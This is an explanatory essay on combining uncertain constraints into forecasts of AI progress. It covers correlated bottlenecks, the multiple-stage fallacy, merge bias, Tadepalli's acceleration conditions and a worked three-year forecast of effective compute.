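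Some critics object that AI research lacks good measures of progress and that building them takes scarce data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that pretraining loss is already a reliable measure and that others are possible, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also argues that most improvements in pretraining data have come from better filtering and synthetic text, and that AI researchers could provide both without experts from other fields.

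If this is right, neither data nor a lack of new questions is a serious bottleneck for AI research. The comparison with mathematics is less helpful for compute, because checking a finished proof takes little computation, while testing whether a training method works at scale may take an enormous training run.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes compute and other constraints don't tighten as research speeds up.

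Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 27 November 2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making much better use of a fixed supply of compute and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect improvements of many factors of ten. Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate AI research, probably in 2027, and thinks limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. If Erdil is right, AI could take over most of a lab's research and still need many more years of growth in compute and data to automate the rest of the economy.

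## How should several uncertain constraints become one forecast?

A forecaster can combine uncertain constraints by simulating many possible futures, working out how the inputs interact in each one, and counting how often each outcome occurs. One common shortcut is to check constraints one at a time, which makes continued progress look too likely because each constraint may seem passable by itself. Another is to multiply the probabilities of passing each constraint as if they were unrelated, which usually makes progress look too unlikely.

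### Chances that depend on each other

Suppose power, chips, data and money each have an 80% chance of being plentiful enough for AI training to stay on trend until 2030. Each will probably be plentiful enough, but the trend needs all four. If they are independent, the chance is $0.8^4$, or 41%. If they stand or fall together, it is 80%. A forecaster who knows nothing about how they are related can say only that the chance is between 20% and 80%. For $n$ constraints with chances $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

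$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all pass})\ \le\ \min_i\, p_i$$

The lower limit applies when no two shortages ever happen together, so the four 20% chances of failure add up to 80%.

Shared causes usually make it more likely that all the inputs will be sufficient than if the inputs were independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that investors abandon AI, in which case all four inputs fall short. Otherwise, each one independently has an 89% chance of being sufficient. Each input then has an 80% chance overall, and the chance that all four suffice is 56%, compared with 41% if they were fully independent. One shortage can also make another less likely, as when scarce memory delays a power shortage, and this lowers the chance that all four suffice.

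### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a 2016 Facebook post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised forecasters who split an event into many stages, give each one a probability and multiply them to get a tiny number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

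According to Yudkowsky, the worst mistake is to estimate the probabilities of later stages without assuming that all the earlier stages have gone well. In the example with investors, learning that chips are plentiful rules out a collapse in investment, so the chance that power is plentiful rises from 80% to 89%. The correct product is therefore $0.8 \times 0.89^3$, or 56%. Even people who know to do this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

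Forecasters also forget that there may be several ways past an obstacle. Suppose developers have four independent ways to make up for scarce text, each with a 30% chance of working well enough. The chance that at least one works is 76%, although every one of them will probably fail. (If the four are related in some unknown way, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.)

The last mistake is avoiding extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for a single step will put that chance at 35% at most.

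Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was for a blog post that estimated the odds of being frozen after death and later revived. Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the post, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had used conditional probabilities and saw no serious alternative route to revival. He conceded that it is hard to update far enough when imagining that earlier steps have succeeded. His first version also had so many catch-all categories that it gave a 75% chance of failure for "other" reasons. But Kaufman defended the method in general, arguing that listing the steps helps people avoid planning too optimistically. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he says it works much better than guessing the total.

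Businesses can measure how many of the people who reach each step in a process go on to the next, so their probabilities are already conditional. AI forecasters can't measure how often a memory shortage is followed by a power shortage, because they don't have many AI industries to compare. Splitting a forecast into stages is still useful, but forecasters have to think explicitly about what success at one stage implies for the next.

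### The lowest of several ceilings

A pass-or-fail result also doesn't distinguish missing a target by 5% from missing it by 95%, so it is better to estimate how much progress each input would allow. When a project needs every input, the input that allows the least progress sets the limit, and the average of that limit is lower than the average for any single input.

Suppose power limits a training run to either $10^{28}$ or $10^{30}$ FLOP with equal probability, and chips independently do the same. Both limits are high only a quarter of the time, so the lower one is $10^{28.5}$ on average, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A forecaster who averages each limit first and then takes the lower average gets $10^{29}$, about three times as much.

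For $n$ equal ceilings that are normally distributed in orders of magnitude, with median $m$, standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the average of the lowest is

$$m - c_n\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of ceilings and is about 1.03 for four. The correlation matters because a shared cause moves all the ceilings together, and only the remaining differences between them can pull the lowest one down. The table shows how far the average minimum falls below each median if every ceiling has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude.

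| Number of ceilings | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 times lower | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 3.3 times lower | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 5.1 times lower | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |

The effect is large only when the ceilings are close together. If two ceilings are independent and one has a median ten times the other's, the average minimum is only about 6% below the lower median. Forecasters can therefore leave out distant ceilings with little loss of accuracy, unless those ceilings are very uncertain.

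Project managers call the same problem merge bias because it arises where parallel parts of a schedule merge. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a building that needs two tests before it can open. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36%, and a third such test lowers it to 22%. In one Coast Guard shipbuilding schedule, 57 activities led into a single milestone. Even if each independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have only a 56% chance. GAO recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for every activity, works out the finish date and repeats this many times.

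Epoch AI used this kind of simulation for its 2024 estimate of the largest training run possible by 2030. For each input, it chose a low, a middle and a high value, and estimated a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, that the true value was lower. It also treated related inputs, such as the amounts of text and images on the internet, as correlated.

### When the minimum is too harsh

Taking the minimum is right for chips and the power to run them, but it exaggerates a shortage if other inputs can partly replace the scarce one. If compute could grow tenfold but data only twofold, the minimum rule limits progress to twofold. The CES function with equal weights gives 3.3-fold progress if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and 4.5-fold if it is 1.

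Epoch AI's data ceiling assumes that developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, but a developer that runs out of text can still train a larger model on the text it has. Epoch AI estimates from the Chinchilla formula that developers could go up to 3,000 times beyond the usual balance before extra compute reduced the loss only a tenth as fast as it normally would. Compute therefore starts to become less useful at the lower end of the data ceiling, $6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, but training can continue past it.

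When developers can choose between alternative routes, the forecast should use the limit of the least constrained route. A developer can train a model on one huge campus or across several sites, so Epoch AI took the larger of the two routes' limits in each simulated future. Training across several sites requires both power and fast connections between the sites, so Epoch AI first took the smaller of the power and connection limits for that route. Taking the minimum of all the limits would have let a shortage of connections lower the forecast even when a company could train its model on a single campus.

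### Two conditions for acceleration

In Tadepalli's worked example, progress needs two things at once. He asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In his model, this requires enough growth in both *efficiency*, which is how much research each chip does on tasks that AI can perform, and *capability*, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only capability grew, the same AI labour would be spread over more and more tasks, and if only efficiency grew, the tasks left to people would limit progress.

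Each condition compares the gains from research with the growth in research effort:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

Here $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_R$ that of research staff and $g_h$ that of METR's time horizon. Better software accounts for a share $s$ of the growth in the horizon, and $k$ determines how fast the share of work left to people shrinks as the horizon grows. Tadepalli estimated $k$ from how long METR's tasks take people. At his central value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. That value depends on only 15 tasks that take longer than four hours.

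With Tadepalli's central values, $r_E$ is 1.07 and $r_C$ is 3.45. Because the inputs are very uncertain, he also drew 200,000 random combinations of them. Efficiency passed in 56% of these draws, capability in 85% and both in 49%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck. The lower of the two returns had a median of 0.99, below the separate medians of 1.07 for efficiency and 2.01 for capability, which is the same bias as with the ceilings.

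Both conditions divide by the growth of research staff, $g_R$, so both are easier to meet in a draw where staff grew slowly. The conditions therefore pass together slightly more often than they would if they were independent, which would give a joint figure of about 48%. With only the separate figures of 56% and 85%, a forecaster could have narrowed the joint figure to between 41% and 56%.

The model leaves out experimental compute, which may be the most important bottleneck. Compute in the model only runs AI researchers, and their experiments use none. Suppose ample experimental compute were a third condition with a 50% chance of holding. The joint figure would be about 25% if this condition were independent of the other two, and anywhere from 0% to 49% if the dependence were unknown. The model also leaves out some reasons for a faster acceleration. It counts AI with better research judgement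 than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it never has AI fully automate research. Tadepalli warns that 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of an acceleration.

### Measuring which uncertainty matters

A *sensitivity index* shows how much a forecast would improve if one input became known. Let $Y$ be 1 if acceleration occurs in a draw and 0 if it does not. Its variance measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the index for an input $x_i$ is

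$$S_i = 1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x_i)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

This index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned $x_i$ exactly. For example, suppose the chance of acceleration is 80% if an input is high and 20% if it is low, and the two are equally likely. The overall chance is 50%, so the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Once the forecaster knows the input, the variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ either way. Learning the input removes 0.09 of the original 0.25, so the index is 36%.

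The table gives the indices from Tadepalli's study. The growth rates are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed by knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Effect of a longer horizon on human work ($k$) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
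| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the other five inputs would remove only 24% of the uncertainty. Another 31% would disappear only if the forecaster knew efficiency growth together with some of the other inputs.

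Knowing the time horizon's exact growth rate would help a forecaster very little here, despite the attention it gets. By November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months in Tadepalli's central case. Using the newer figure raises capability's returns by about a fifth, but this makes little difference because capability was rarely the bottleneck.

An index also depends on the range the forecaster chose. σ looks unimportant partly because Tadepalli's range stops at 0.83, whereas the capability condition would always hold if σ were 1 or more. σ has no effect on the efficiency condition because the model leaves out experiments. In a model where experimental compute is scarce, σ between labour and compute could easily matter most.

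### Keeping rival models apart

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 if researchers need raw compute and at roughly zero if they need near-frontier experiments. Averaging the two estimates gives 1.24, which describes neither situation.

| Assumption | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| σ near 0 | No change |
| σ = 2.58 | 330 times as fast |
| Average σ of 1.24 | 93 times as fast |

If the two models are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that research becomes more than ten times as fast. The averaged model makes this look certain. A forecaster should therefore calculate the result under each model and weight each result. Someone who thinks the truth is in between, as Tom Davidson does, can add a third model.

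Weighted branches are also easier to update. Suppose a lab tests ten times the labour with the same compute. The first model predicts no gain and the second predicts a 4.6-fold gain. If the result is nine times as likely under the second model, that model's weight rises from 50% to 90%. A forecaster using an averaged σ would adjust it slightly and still have a value that no evidence supports.

Averaging is fine for several noisy measurements of the same thing, but it can be hard to tell whether estimates measure the same thing. Tadepalli's efficiency growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Three of them, based on image recognition, the training of language models and the price of running them, are between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments, is 0.09 and counts only gains that don't depend on larger training runs.

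A rough recalculation that keeps the four estimates separate gives the efficiency condition a 74% chance of holding if the estimate from prices is right, 66% if the one from language-model training is right, 56% for image recognition, and almost no chance for the retraining experiments. Combining these with Tadepalli's weights gives about 57%, close to his 56%. Averaging the estimates barely changed the total in this case, but it hid that one estimate almost rules out acceleration. A forecaster who saw the separate results would know to investigate whether gains depend on larger runs.

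### A procedure

1. Choose one outcome, one unit and one date, such as the growth of a leading lab's effective compute by the end of 2029.
2. Write down how the inputs combine. Use the minimum for inputs that are useless without each other, the maximum for alternative routes, and a CES function or a product for inputs that can partly replace each other.
3. Estimate a range for how much of each input will be available, rather than a chance that it will be "enough". Check that no shortage appears twice under different names.
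4. Look for shared causes, such as investment. Draw these first in each simulated future, then draw the other inputs given the result.
5. Keep rival models as separate branches and give each a weight.
6. Simulate many futures and record the outcome and the binding limit in each one.
7. Remove each limit in turn and rerun the simulation. Then remove them in pairs, because two strong complements may each look harmless alone.
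8. Calculate which unknown would narrow the forecast most, look for evidence about it and update the weights.

### A small forecast of effective compute

This example applies the procedure to a leading lab over the three years from December 2026. It is small enough to calculate by hand. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, roughly in line with current estimates.

There is a 75% chance that investment stays strong. If it does, the lab could afford 64 times its present compute by the end of 2029, which would be fourfold growth a year, about the recent pace. If investment is weak, the lab can afford only four times its present compute by then.

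Chip supply allows either 8 or 32 times the present compute, equivalent to twofold or 3.2-fold growth a year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the world's total AI compute because they still use only part of it. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on total chip production. The lower chip ceiling has a 40% chance if investment is strong and an 80% chance if it is weak, because suppliers build fewer factories when investment is weak. Power allows either 16 or 128 times the present compute, and its lower ceiling has a 30% chance if investment is strong and a 60% chance if it is weak.

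The lab needs money, chips and power together, so its compute is the minimum of the three:

| What happens | Chance | Growth in compute | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak investment | 25% | 4-fold | Money |
| Strong investment, few chips | 30% | 8-fold | Chips |
| Strong investment, many chips, little power | 13.5% | 16-fold | Power |
| Strong investment, many chips, ample power | 31.5% | 32-fold | Chips |

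Compute grows 11-fold on average, with the average taken in doublings. The average chip ceiling is 16-fold, and the averages for money and power are higher, so averaging each limit separately and then taking the lowest would have given too high a forecast. Treating the three limits as independent would have given about 10-fold. The assumed dependence between the limits therefore matters much less in this case than taking the minimum in each future.

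Algorithms add either 5 or 10 doublings of efficiency over the three years if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. These correspond to just over threefold and tenfold gains a year, and they are equally likely. Measured efficiency already includes better training data, so data has no separate ceiling in this example. There are also two equally likely models of what happens when compute grows more slowly. In one, algorithms improve at the same rate anyway. In the other, their doublings fall in proportion to those of compute, because labs can run fewer experiments. If $c$ is the number of doublings of compute and $a$ is 5 or 10, effective compute grows by

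$$c + a \quad\text{or}\quad c + a\cdot\frac{c}{6}$$

doublings, since six doublings is fourfold growth a year for three years. The model in which algorithms help only if training runs grow has no branch here, because Kaplan reports that some of Anthropic's best models came from fairly small runs.

The average forecast is 9.5 doublings, or about 700-fold growth in effective compute. The 80% range runs from about 40-fold to 16,000-fold. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, the average would be about 12,000-fold. The next table shows what each unknown contributes.

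| Unknown | Cases in which it binds | Gain in effective compute if removed | Uncertainty removed by knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 61.5% | 3.2-fold | 20% |
| Money | 25% | 1.4-fold | 19% |
| Power | 13.5% | 1.2-fold | 4% |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | – | – | 36% |
| Whether algorithms depend on compute | – | – | 22% |

Chips are the most common limit and the most valuable one to remove. Removing both the chip and power limits gives a 5.3-fold gain, more than the 3.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects, because the two are complements.

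Learning more about algorithms would narrow the forecast more than better information about chips would. Learning the rate of algorithmic progress would move the average from 700-fold to either 180-fold or 2,800-fold. Learning whether algorithms depend on compute would move it to about 240-fold or 2,100-fold. The average also depends on how the two models are weighted. Raising the weight on the model with experiments from 50% to 90% lowers the average to about 300-fold.

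The example leaves out the possibility that AI sets off a self-sustaining acceleration in research. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should add it as another branch, in which each doubling of efficiency arrives faster than the last. Raising the average rate of algorithmic progress instead would make the forecast slightly too fast if the acceleration never starts and far too slow if it does.

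AI companies have started to publish data that could settle some of this uncertainty. OpenAI has released its pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan has released Anthropic's in response. If both companies added the compute used for each model, outsiders could estimate how quickly pretraining methods are improving, though not the gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) also reports how the company divides its compute. If Anthropic publishes this breakdown regularly, forecasters could see whether algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute grows more slowly, which is where the two models in the example differ.
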